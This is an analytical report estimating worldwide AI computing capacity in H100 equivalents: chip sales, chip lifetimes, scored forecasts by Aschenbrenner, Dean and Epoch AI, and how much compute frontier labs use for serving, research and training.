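Including chipmakers other than Nvidia raises the growth rate a little. In the first three quarters of 2025, Google's TPU sales, measured in H100 equivalents, were 4.2 times as high as a year earlier, while Nvidia's sales were 2.9 times as high.

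The number format explains almost none of the difference between the two analyses. The earlier one counted 16-bit operations and the later one 8-bit operations, but an A100 performs about 0.32 times as many operations per second as an H100 in both formats. The format will matter more as Rubin chips become more common.

The two analyses agree well on the total computing power of Nvidia chips running at the end of 2024. The earlier one estimated 3.9 × 10²¹ operations per second, or 3.9 million H100e, assuming that chips start running three months after they are sold. In the later data, Nvidia had sold about 3.5 million H100e from 2022 through September 2024. Adding 0.3 million for older chips gives 3.8 million.

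The two sources agree less well on the starting point. The earlier analysis estimates about 0.86 million H100e at the end of 2022, while the later sales data, with the same allowance for older chips, imply only about 0.6 million. A high starting point makes later growth look slower, so the 2.3 figure is probably somewhat too low for the years after 2022.

### The world total

When Epoch AI released its sales database on January 8, 2026, it estimated the world total at more than 15 million H100e, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. By the end of that month, after Epoch AI had raised its TPU estimates, the entries in its table totaled 18 million, but the table was missing most of Nvidia's and Google's sales for the last quarter of 2025. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that roughly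 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* says the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025. That is about the same as their total capacity measured in H100-equivalents, so the average chip sold until then was about as powerful as an H100.

Not all of these chips were running. About 16 million H100e were in use at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

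Nvidia's supply for 2026 comes to about 22 million H100e, and Google's TPU supply to about 7.5 million. Other makers had 13% of sales in the last quarter of 2025. If they have kept that share, the industry will sell about 34 million H100e in 2026. This would bring the world's total capacity to about 54 million H100e by the end of the year, with a plausible range of 48 to 60 million. By the end of October, the industry had sold roughly 20 million of the 34 million, which brought the total to about 40 million.

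These estimates fit Epoch AI's growth rates. Epoch estimates that the total tripled in 2025, so about 13.5 million H100e were sold that year, and 2.5 times that is 34 million. Epoch also reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. Sales through September 2025 came to about 16 million H100e, and 2.6 times that is 42 million. The agreement is reassuring but not independent confirmation, because both sets of estimates rely on Nvidia's and Broadcom's revenue.

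Useful capacity may be growing faster than peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 over the same year. That measure accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, and newer systems have improved in all three.

### More chips or better chips?

Growth in computing power equals growth in the number of chips multiplied by growth in computing power per chip. It also equals growth in spending multiplied by growth in computing power per dollar. The next table shows both breakdowns for Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs combined, using the yearly estimates for each.

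| Growth factor | 2024 to 2025 | 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| H100e per chip | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Spending on chips | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| H100e per dollar | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Total H100e sold | 3.0 | 2.4 |

Most of the growth in 2025 came from better chips, and only 14% came from a larger number of chips. In 2026 the larger number accounts for about 44%, though this share is uncertain because the 2026 figures are partly forecasts. Both shares are calculated from the logarithms of the growth factors, which can be added together.

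Epoch AI's sales table shows a similar pattern for all five makers. Between the first three quarters of 2024 and the same quarters of 2025, the number of chips sold rose by 29%, while their total computing power rose 2.8 times. The average chip's computing power rose from 0.57 to 1.26 H100e. Leaving out Amazon, whose numbers Epoch AI has since revised, hardly changes these growth rates.

Computing power per dollar rose a lot in 2025 but little in 2026 because of the chip generations Nvidia sold each year. The H100 and H200 cost about $28,000 per H100e in 2024, while the GPU in a GB200 rack cost about $15,000 per H100e. In 2026 Nvidia mostly sold the B300, which costs more than the GB200's GPU but is no faster in 8-bit work, so the price per H100e rose to about $17,000. Rubin would lower it to about $8,300, but it arrived too late to affect most of the year's sales.

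Epoch AI has found the same uneven progress. Adjusted for inflation, performance per dollar has improved by an average of 49% a year since 2023. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips replaced older ones. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024.

That 91% is too high for 8-bit work, because Epoch AI multiplied each chip's operations by the bit length of the numbers and used whichever format gave the highest result. Its figures imply that one GPU in a GB300 rack equals nearly four H100s, probably because they use the GPU's faster 4-bit mode. By Epoch AI's estimates, spending on AI chips grew from about $120 billion in 2024 to $196 billion in 2025, a factor of 1.6, while the 8-bit capacity sold grew by a factor of 2.7. Each dollar therefore bought about 66% more 8-bit capacity in 2025 than in 2024.

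Changes in chipmakers' shares of sales had little effect on growth. If TPU sales had grown only as fast as Nvidia's, total capacity sold in the first three quarters of 2025 would have been 2.7 times that of a year earlier, instead of 2.8 times.

The mix of chips has a much larger effect on computing power per dollar. TPUs accounted for about 6% of spending on AI chips in 2025 but provided about a fifth of the computing power. Part of that advantage comes from comparing what Google pays its suppliers with what Nvidia charges its customers.

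### Why the total keeps rising when shipments level off

The total grows by whatever the industry ships each year, so it can keep rising quickly even if shipments stop growing. If the total grows by a factor of G in a year, that year's shipments make up this share of the new total:

share = 1 − 1/G

For G = 3.3, the share is 70%. If the industry ships the same amount the following year, the total grows from 100% to 170%, or 1.7 times. If shipments double, they add 140%, and the total grows 2.4 times. For the total to grow 3.3 times again, shipments would also have to grow 3.3 times.

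The next table continues this example for three years. At the start, the total has just grown 3.3 times.

| Yearly change in shipments | Growth of the total, first year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve | 1.35 times | 1.13 times | 1.06 times |
| Stay level | 1.70 times | 1.41 times | 1.29 times |
| Double | 2.39 times | 2.16 times | 2.08 times |

Even if shipments fell by half, total AI computing capacity would still grow by 35% in the first year, so someone tracking only the total might not notice the drop.

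Rapid growth in total computing capacity is weak evidence that the buildout is still accelerating. The total tripled in 2025 even though growth in new sales had already slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Quarterly shipments are better figures to watch because they show a slowdown first, but they are noisier, and a poor quarter may only mean that customers are waiting for the next chip.

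If the total reaches 54 million H100e at the end of 2026, with 34 million of them sold that year, and shipments stay at that level in 2027, the total would reach 88 million at the end of 2027. Capacity would grow by a factor of 1.6 in a year without any increase in annual production.

Sales data that omit earlier years can also make the total appear to grow too fast. Epoch AI's sales figures begin in 2022 and leave out roughly 0.3 million H100e of older Nvidia chips. Those chips made up more than half of Nvidia's actual total at the end of 2022, but less than 2% of the world total at the end of 2025. A trend fitted to cumulative sales since 2022 would therefore start far too low and rise too steeply. Fitting the trend to quarterly sales avoids this problem.

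### When old chips retire

These totals assume that every chip sold is still in use, but evidence on how long GPUs last varies widely. In its earlier analysis, Epoch AI compared two records of failures. Ostrouchov and colleagues (2017) followed 18,688 Nvidia GPUs over six years and found an average of 2.9 years between failures per GPU. Grattafiori and colleagues (2024) reported 268 GPU failures in 54 days among 16,384 H100s, or one failure every nine years per GPU. Many of these failures could be repaired, so chips may last longer than either figure suggests. Epoch AI assumed an average life of five years.

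Total computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.3 a year whether chips were assumed to last three, five or nine years on average, though assuming a three-year life lowered the total from about 4 × 10²¹ to 3 × 10²¹ operations per second.

An error in the assumed chip lifetime has little effect on the estimated growth rate because, when sales grow steadily, old chips make up a small and nearly constant share of the total. If sales grow 2.5 times a year, chips more than three years old are about 6% of everything ever sold, and chips more than five years old are about 1%. Excluding the chips more than three years old lowers each year's total by about 6%, which leaves the growth rate unchanged.

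This also holds for the current estimates. If every chip stopped working after exactly three years, the total at the end of 2026 would lose the 1.6 million H100e sold in 2022 and 2023, and the total at the end of 2025 would lose 0.3 million. Capacity would still grow about 2.7 times during 2026.

Chip lifetimes become important once sales stop growing. If the industry sold 34 million H100e every year from 2026 on, the total in use would level off at 102 million at the end of 2028 if chips lasted three years, or at 204 million at the end of 2031 if they lasted six. A long-range forecast therefore needs a good estimate of chip lifetimes, even though a calculation of past growth does not.

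Companies also stop using chips for the most demanding work long before they discard them. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the median time between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. Older chips can still run models for users or train smaller ones, so they belong in the world total, but they add little to the capacity available for the largest training runs.

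### TPUs in the world total

An increase in TPU production changes Google's capacity much more than the world's. Google owned about five million H100e at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world total. If TPU production is 7.5 million H100e in 2026 and most of it goes to Google, Google would end the year with about 13.6 million H100e, including its purchases from Nvidia. Both Google's capacity and the world's would then be about 2.7 times their size at the end of 2025.

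If TPU production instead reached 10 million H100e, the top of the plausible range, and Google received the same share, Google's capacity would grow 3.1 times and the world's 2.8 times. A third more TPUs would add about 15% to Google's total but less than 5% to the world's.

Even that assumes the additional TPUs don't replace other chips, which they might, because TSMC has too few 3-nanometer wafers for all its customers. One wafer yields about 6.4 Rubins or 13.7 TPU v7s. In 8-bit operations, those Rubins equal about 57 H100s and the TPUs about 32, so moving a wafer from Nvidia to Google would raise Google's capacity but reduce the world total. In 16-bit operations, a Rubin equals only about four H100s, so the wafer would provide the equivalent of 26 H100s as Rubins or 32 as TPUs, and moving it to Google would raise the world total.

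## How well have forecasts of AI compute done?

Most forecasts from 2024 and 2025 were too low. The world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2026 will be about 35% larger than the most detailed forecast from spring 2025 implied. Spending on AI data centers in 2026 will be more than 50% higher than a prominent forecast from June 2024. But that forecast was almost exactly right about the size of the largest data center.

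Each score below is the outcome divided by the forecast, so a score above 1 means the forecast was too low. The outcomes are estimates too, and those for 2026 are partly projections, so a difference of 10% means little.

### The largest single data center

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He started from the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022, which reportedly had about 25,000 A100s, or roughly 10,000 H100e. The compute used to train leading models had been growing about 3.2-fold a year. Aschenbrenner assumed that the largest cluster would grow at the same rate, or tenfold every two years.

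| Year (approximate) | Forecast, H100e | Forecast cost | Forecast power | Largest site so far or planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions of dollars | 0.1 GW | 100,000 H100e in September 2024 |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | 1.1 million in June 2026 |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | 3.7 million planned for January 2028 |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | |

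The 2024 site was Colossus 1, according to Epoch AI. The 2026 site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the site cost $35.8 billion and has 946 megawatts of IT power, which covers the computing hardware but not the cooling. The forecast for 2026 therefore scores 1.1 on computing power, and the estimated cost is within Aschenbrenner's range.

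The power forecast was slightly too low. Aschenbrenner's figure of one kilowatt per H100e included cooling. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) usually adds 40% for cooling and losses at sites that hyperscalers don't run. Adding 40% would bring Colossus 2 to about 1.3 gigawatts and give the forecast a score of 1.3.

The close match on computing power was partly luck. Aschenbrenner rounded to powers of ten and gave only approximate years, and at his growth rate a shift of six months changes the forecast by a factor of 1.8. He was also forecasting training clusters, while Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor all use Colossus 2, so a single training run may not use the whole site.

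Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2028 is harder to judge. Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, found that the computing power of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is growth of 3.3 times a year, slightly faster than Aschenbrenner assumed. If it continued, the largest site would reach 10 million H100e in spring 2028. The sites now under construction won't reach that size. The largest that Epoch AI projects for January 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100e. A bigger site could still open late in 2028, since Colossus 2 took only 16 months to go from land clearing to 1.1 million H100e.

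Aschenbrenner's power forecast for 2028 will probably be much too high, because he assumed that chips would hardly become more efficient. Ten million H100e of Rubin chips need about 3.2 gigawatts, not the 10 he forecast. The record for power at one site has doubled only every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the largest planned site is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, with 2.3 gigawatts of IT power in 2028. At Colossus 2's cost per megawatt, Fairwater would cost about $86 billion, close to the $100 billion cluster that Microsoft and OpenAI were rumored to be planning for 2028 when Aschenbrenner wrote.

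A more cautious forecast was less accurate over a shorter period. In April 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that the leading system's performance would grow by a factor of 2.5 each year. Starting from Colossus 1, which had 200,000 H100e in February 2025, that rate gives a leading system of about 680,000 H100e in June 2026, for a score of 1.6.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that the leading system in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, about one-eleventh of the 100 gigawatts Aschenbrenner projected. Their different growth rates for computing power account for about a threefold difference over five years. Most of the rest comes from their assumptions about how efficient chips will become.

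Epoch AI also expected construction to take longer than now seems likely. Its 2025 paper *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gave late 2029 or 2030 as the expected date for Hyperion, but Epoch AI now projects 2028.

### The world total

Aschenbrenner separately forecast that worldwide AI investment would roughly double every year, from $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026 and $8 trillion in 2030. He expected the industry to ship 5–10 million H100e in 2024, "10s of millions" in 2026 and about 100 million in 2028.

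The most detailed forecast was Romeo Dean's. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimated the computing power available in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems surpass human researchers in 2027. Dean expected computing power for a given area of silicon to grow by a factor of 1.35 a year, in line with its past trend. He expected packaging and memory capacity to double each year, but newer chips to be harder to make, so the area of chips produced would grow by a factor of 1.65. Together, these imply that total computing power would grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year.

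No one publishes the world's total AI investment, so the outcomes in the next table assume that chips account for half of it. Colossus 2 supports that assumption. Its 440,000 GPUs would cost about $19 billion at $43,000 each, or 53% of its total cost. Spending on AI chips was about $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, and will be roughly $390 billion in 2026.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Score |
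|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: H100e shipped in 2024 | 5–10 million | 5 million | 0.7 |
| Aschenbrenner: H100e shipped in 2026 | tens of millions | 34 million | in range |
| Aschenbrenner: AI investment in 2024 | $150 billion | $240 billion | 1.6 |
| Aschenbrenner: AI investment in 2026 | $500 billion | $780 billion | 1.6 |
| Dean: H100e made in 2025 | 11 million | 13.5 million | 1.2 |
| Dean: H100e made in 2026 | 25 million | 34 million | 1.4 |
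| Dean: total H100e, end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million | 1.1 |
| Dean: total H100e, end of 2026 | 40 million | 54 million | 1.35 |
| Dean: AI data center spending in 2025 | $400 billion | $390 billion | 1.0 |
| Dean: AI data center spending in 2026 | $600 billion | $780 billion | 1.3 |

The score of 0.7 is based on the middle of Aschenbrenner's range. Dean's score for the end of 2026 could be from 1.2 to 1.5, because the estimate of 54 million H100e is uncertain.

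Dean's score of 1.1 for the end of 2025 makes the forecast look better than it was, because two errors offset each other. Dean thought the world had 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI's later figures imply about 6.7 million. Dean also expected the total to roughly double in 2025, but it tripled. Dean forecast that the total would grow 4.7 times between the end of 2024 and the end of 2026, but it will have grown about 8 times, so the score for growth alone is 1.7.

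The choice of number format slightly affects the result for 2026. Dean expected a Rubin GPU to do six times as many 16-bit operations as an H100, but it does only about four times as many. Counting each Rubin as four H100s instead of nearly nine would lower the 2026 output to about 30 million H100e, and the score would fall from 1.4 to 1.2.

Dean also forecast how much computing power the leading AI company would use, basing that company on OpenAI. The forecast for around the end of 2025 was 1.6 million H100e, or 9% of 18 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million. The forecast for training was much further off. Dean projected that the leading company would finish a model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ operations in February 2026. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of, for Grok 4, used about an eighth of that, although companies rarely publish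 such figures.

### Epoch AI's study of scaling to 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from August 2024, estimated what would be possible, whereas Aschenbrenner and Dean predicted what would happen. It concluded that by 2030 a company could probably carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. It estimated that chip production could supply 100 million H100e for one such run, with a range of 20 to 400 million. That range is so wide that even the 2030 outcome may be a weak test of the method, but some of the growth rates behind the range can already be tested.

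Epoch AI expected production of GPU dies to grow by 30–100% a year. Nvidia's output went from about 4.4 million dies in fiscal 2025 to 8.7 million in fiscal 2026, and will be roughly 13.5 million in fiscal 2027. Growth was close to 100% in the first year and will be about 55% in the second, both within the forecast range. The number of finished GPUs grew by only 20% in the first year, but the forecast was for dies, and Blackwell and Rubin GPUs have two each.

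The study's packaging assumptions also held up reasonably well. TSMC planned to reach about 34,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024 and then expand by 60% a year, which would bring it to about 87,000 by the end of 2026. Current estimates for that date range from 90,000 to 130,000, or 1.0 to 1.5 times that figure.

The power capacity of AI data centers has grown much faster than Epoch AI assumed. Its central estimate was that AI data centers in the United States would grow from 3 gigawatts of IT power at the end of 2023 to about 30 in 2030, or 47% a year. At that rate, they would reach 9.5 gigawatts at the end of 2026.

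The actual figure will probably be about 17 gigawatts. All the chips sold by then will need at least 37 gigawatts worldwide, and about 70% of AI data centers are in the United States, which gives 26 gigawatts. Subtracting cooling and losses leaves about 21, and roughly a fifth of the chips will not yet be installed. The score is therefore about 1.8. Epoch AI deliberately made a conservative assumption that the power supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts expected.

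### How small errors in a growth rate add up

Suppose someone assumes the wrong yearly growth factor. After n years, the score will be:

score = (true growth factor ÷ assumed growth factor)ⁿ

Small differences in yearly growth rates compound into large differences in forecasts. Epoch AI's rate of 2.3 times a year for Nvidia's chips gives 12-fold growth over three years, while its rate of 3.3 times a year for all makers gives 36-fold growth, so a 43% difference in the yearly rate becomes a threefold difference in the result. If the true rate is 2.8 times a year and a forecaster assumes 2.5, the forecast is 29% too low after three years and half the true value after six.

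Neither rate would have predicted 2026 well. Starting from 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2024, growth of 2.3 times a year gives 35 million at the end of 2026, and 3.3 times gives 73 million. The current estimate of 54 million implies growth of about 2.8 times a year.

An error that looks large when measured in chips can be small when measured in time. When capacity grows 2.8 times a year, a forecast with a score of 1.35 is only about three and a half months late, and even a threefold error corresponds to about 13 months. Dean's forecast was therefore quite accurate for someone who wants to know when the world will have enough computing power for some purpose, but a shortfall of a quarter is serious for someone deciding how many power plants to build by a fixed date.

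### Working backwards from Nvidia's share price

Investors who buy Nvidia shares are in effect betting on how much the company will earn, and most of its earnings come from GPUs. In principle, one can therefore work backwards from the share price to the number of GPUs that investors expect. The method starts from the usual formula for what a company is worth:

value = sum over future years of (cash flow in year t ÷ (1 + discount rate)ᵗ)

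The discount rate is the yearly return investors demand, so money that arrives later counts for less. Normally an analyst forecasts a company's cash flows and calculates its value from them. In the reverse calculation, the analyst starts with the company's stock market value and finds the growth in cash flow that would justify it. Dividing that cash flow by an assumed profit margin gives sales, and dividing sales by an assumed price gives the number of Nvidia GPUs. Dividing that number by Nvidia's market share gives the number of GPUs worldwide.

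After *AI 2027* came out, one blogger did this calculation and estimated that 16 million GPUs would be produced in 2027:

$250 billion of sales × 92% from GPUs ÷ $18,000 per GPU ÷ 80% market share = 16 million

The $250 billion figure for 2027 was analysts' average forecast of Nvidia's revenue. The blogger used the share price only for later years.

Dean had forecast 60 million H100e for 2027, nearly four times as many. The blogger concluded that Dean's assumptions were hard, though not impossible, to reconcile with Nvidia's valuation. But the two figures use different units. Dean expected the 60 million H100e to require only as much silicon as 25 million H100s, because newer chips do more work per unit of area. Measured in silicon, Dean's forecast would be about 1.6 times as large.

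It isn't clear whether the $250 billion was for calendar 2027 or for Nvidia's fiscal 2027, which is nearly over. Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2027 will be about $420 billion, which gives a score of 1.7. For calendar 2027, Nvidia expects about $740 billion, which would give a score of 3.

The calculation for fiscal 2027 underestimated the dollar total and overestimated the number of chips. It implies that Nvidia would sell 12.8 million GPUs, but the company will sell about seven million, because a Blackwell costs around $40,000 rather than the $18,000 used in the calculation. Those seven million GPUs provide as much computing power as about 22 million H100s, so treating the 12.8 million as H100s would have underestimated it.

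The blogger's ranges for later years are too wide to be useful. They run from 15 million to 250 million GPUs in 2030, and from 30 million to 30 billion in 2035.

Part of that width comes from the discount rate and long-run growth. If a company's cash flow grows steadily forever, its value equals next year's cash flow divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. A value of $1 trillion therefore requires $60 billion of cash flow next year at a 10% discount rate and 4% growth, but $110 billion at 13% and 2%. Both pairs are within the ranges the blogger used.

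Competition matters more, because the same share price can be consistent with very different numbers of GPUs sold. Suppose investors expect Nvidia to generate $100 billion of cash a year. If it keeps half of its sales as cash and charges $40,000 per GPU, it has to sell five million GPUs a year. If competition cuts the price to $10,000 and Nvidia keeps only 10% of its sales as cash, it has to sell 100 million.

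Nvidia's share price may also reflect an average of very different futures. A small chance that AI transforms the economy could account for much of the price, even if most investors expect modest sales. The price would then imply a level of sales that no investor considers likely.

### Which way the errors went

Forecasts of spending were usually too low. Aschenbrenner noted that analysts expected Nvidia's revenue to be about $120–130 billion in 2025, while he predicted more than $200 billion. Actual revenue was about $215 billion. He also cited a forecast by AMD, Nvidia's competitor, that the market for AI accelerators would reach $400 billion in 2027. The market will be almost that large in 2026. Analysts have also repeatedly raised their forecasts for hyperscaler capex and TPU production.

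TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow by 50% a year. Spending on AI chips has grown by about 80% a year since 2024, so a forecast that applied TSMC's rate from 2024 would be about 30% too low for 2026. The companies closest to production therefore did not forecast clearly better than outsiders. They may have had a reason to be cautious, since a chipmaker that builds too many factories loses money on them for years.

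Forecasts of the number of chips have instead been too high, although there are fewer examples. Aschenbrenner expected Nvidia to ship about five million data center GPUs in 2024, and it shipped about four million. The blogger's forecast for Nvidia was almost twice the actual number, but the chips were also much more expensive and powerful than expected, so a forecaster can be right about spending and still be badly wrong about the number of chips.

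Forecasters were least successful at predicting what would limit production. Epoch AI, in a 2024 study, and Dean both expected packaging and memory to be the main limits on chips, and Dean considered it very unlikely that a shortage of processor wafers would limit production within three years. By September 2026, about 17 months after Dean's forecast, TSMC was short of 3-nanometer wafers. Dean had assumed AI chips would use no more than about 40% of TSMC's advanced capacity by 2027. Chiam and colleagues now expect them to take 86% of its 3-nanometer output that year, though Dean's figure also covered the older 5-nanometer process.

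It is too early to say how fast errors grow with the length of the forecast. Dean's score for total capacity went from 1.1 after nine months to 1.35 after 21 months, which would be expected if the forecast growth rate was too low. But Aschenbrenner's score for investment was 1.6 in both 2024 and 2026, because his starting figure was too low but his growth rate was about right. His cluster forecast was no worse after two years than after three months.

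The choice of forecasts also makes the record look better than it should. People remember Aschenbrenner's essay partly because events have so far gone roughly as it predicted, and they would probably have forgotten an essay published the same month that predicted a collapse in AI spending.

Some current forecasts still look too low. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025) shows an estimate of 64.8 million H100e. For that estimate to be right, if the total is 54 million at the end of 2026, shipments would have to fall by about two-thirds in 2027, to 11 million. Only three people had contributed to the estimate, so it is weak evidence of what forecasters in general expect.

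### What the record can't show about a downturn

Forecasts have so far been scored only over a period when spending on AI rose every year. Raising each forecast by, say, a third would have corrected the usual underestimate in 2025 and 2026, but it would make forecasts worse in a year when spending fell.

The telecommunications boom of the 1990s shows how quickly such a correction can fail. Aschenbrenner cites it as a precedent for investment on this scale, since telecom companies spent nearly $1 trillion in today's dollars on internet infrastructure between 1996 and 2001. He doesn't discuss the aftermath, in which many of the companies went bankrupt and much of the fiber they had laid went unused for years.

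A wrong estimate of traffic growth contributed to that overbuilding. In the late 1990s, people in the industry often said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which means more than 12-fold growth a year. Researchers at AT&T found that it was doubling roughly every year. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold at the first rate and 8-fold at the second. Demand was growing very fast, but far too slowly for the networks that companies had built.

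Worldwide semiconductor sales fell at the same time, by 32% in 2001 to about $139 billion, after rising by 37% in 2000 to about $204 billion. Someone who expected another 37% rise would have forecast $280 billion for 2001, twice the actual figure. Nobody could have predicted an error that large from how well forecasts had done in the preceding boom years.

Unlike the unused fiber, AI chips are still in short supply, and even old ones rent for more than they cost to run. But spending on AI increasingly depends on outside money, as spending on fiber did in the 1990s. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capex of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Capex did overtake operating cash flow that quarter for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

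A fall in sales would affect the accuracy of shipment forecasts much more than that of total capacity forecasts. If AI chip shipments fell by 32% in 2027, from 34 million H100e to 23 million, total capacity would still grow from 54 million H100e to 77 million. Dean forecast production of 60 million H100e in 2027 and a total of 100 million at the end of the year. Shipments would then be 0.4 times the production forecast, and total capacity would be 0.8 times the forecast total. If shipments instead grew 2.5 times again, both ratios would be 1.4.

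## How much of the new compute goes into training frontier models?

Probably about 4% of the AI computing power running worldwide goes into the final training of frontier models. The five largest frontier labs used roughly 38% of that computing power at the end of 2025, and final training takes about a tenth of a lab's share. The labs use the rest to serve users and run research experiments. These shares can change from year to year, so the number of chips delivered is a poor guide to how much computing power goes into the next model.

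### From owners to users

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and TPUs made up about three-quarters of Google's share, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

Less than a third of Google's compute was working for Google DeepMind, the lab that trains its Gemini models. Epoch AI gets from Google's total to DeepMind's compute in four steps:

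- About 69% of the five million H100e was installed and running, which leaves 3.4 million.
- Half of that went to Google Cloud. DeepMind's models used about 35% of the cloud half, to answer business customers, and the rest went mostly to outside renters such as Anthropic.
- Google kept the other half for itself. DeepMind used about 57% of it, and products such as advertising, search and maps used the rest.
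- DeepMind's share was therefore 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%, or about 1.6 million H100e.

Only the even split between the cloud business and everything else comes from Google. The two DeepMind percentages are largely guesswork, and Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training alone takes about 40% of Google's compute. That would leave only 10% for everything else outside the cloud business, so either that estimate is too high or Google's even split is only approximate.

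Meta owned the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100 chips, but it used roughly half of its running capacity to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so they can get more of it without anyone making more chips. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, about 280,000 H100 equivalents. That equaled almost a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025, but renting it added nothing to the world total.

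### The labs are growing faster than the industry

| Compute in use, millions of H100e | End of 2024 | End of 2025 (90% interval) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 4.5 times |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 3.8 times |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 5.7 times |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 4.0 times |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 3.0 times |
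| Total | 1.47 | 6.13 | 4.2 times |

The figures are Epoch AI's central estimates, and the totals and growth factors are calculated from them. At the end of 2025, the five labs used 38% of the roughly 16 million H100e running worldwide, assuming chips take one quarter to install. If chips take two quarters, the labs' share was about 50%. The world total tripled in 2025 while the labs' compute grew 4.2-fold, so their share rose by a factor of about 1.4.

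The figure for OpenAI is the most reliable because OpenAI has disclosed its electric power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to chips by assuming that OpenAI's additions each year matched the mix of GPUs Nvidia was selling. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending, $16.3 billion in 2025, by rental prices and got 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power.

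The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. The figure of 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025 comes from a memo its rival OpenAI wrote for investors. That would give Anthropic about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, but it reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing during the year. Both figures can be right if most of Anthropic's growth came late in 2025 or if its chips were cheaper. About half of its power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which cost less than Nvidia's.

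OpenAI and Anthropic both kept expanding their compute quickly in 2026. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute during the year, three times as much as in 2025. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel said he expected each company to end the year with more than five gigawatts of compute.

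### Serving, research and final training

A lab uses compute to serve models to customers, run experiments to find better methods, and do the final training runs for the models it releases.

The labs seem to divide their compute fairly evenly between serving and everything else. OpenAI used about half of its compute for serving in 2025 and half for research and training. In 2024 research and training took a larger share, mostly for experiments. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025 and had a gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to reports that Epoch AI relies on. That margin implies $2.7 billion of serving costs, so research and training took about 60% of the total.

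Dylan Patel gives the same 60% for a typical lab and splits it into 50% for research and 10% for developing the models the lab releases. If all five labs follow that pattern, developing released models used about 4% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, research 19% and serving 15%. The remaining 62% was outside these labs.

The size of individual training runs also suggests that training frontier models takes a small share of the new compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that many of these models used far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

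If chips run at a third of their peak 8-bit speed during training, one H100 performs about 6.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 29,000 H100s about 60 days. Those chips equal 2.5% of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. At $2 per H100-hour, the run would cost about $84 million, or 2% of what Anthropic spent on research and training in 2025. This fits an earlier statement by Anthropic, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and was not a 10²⁶-operation model.

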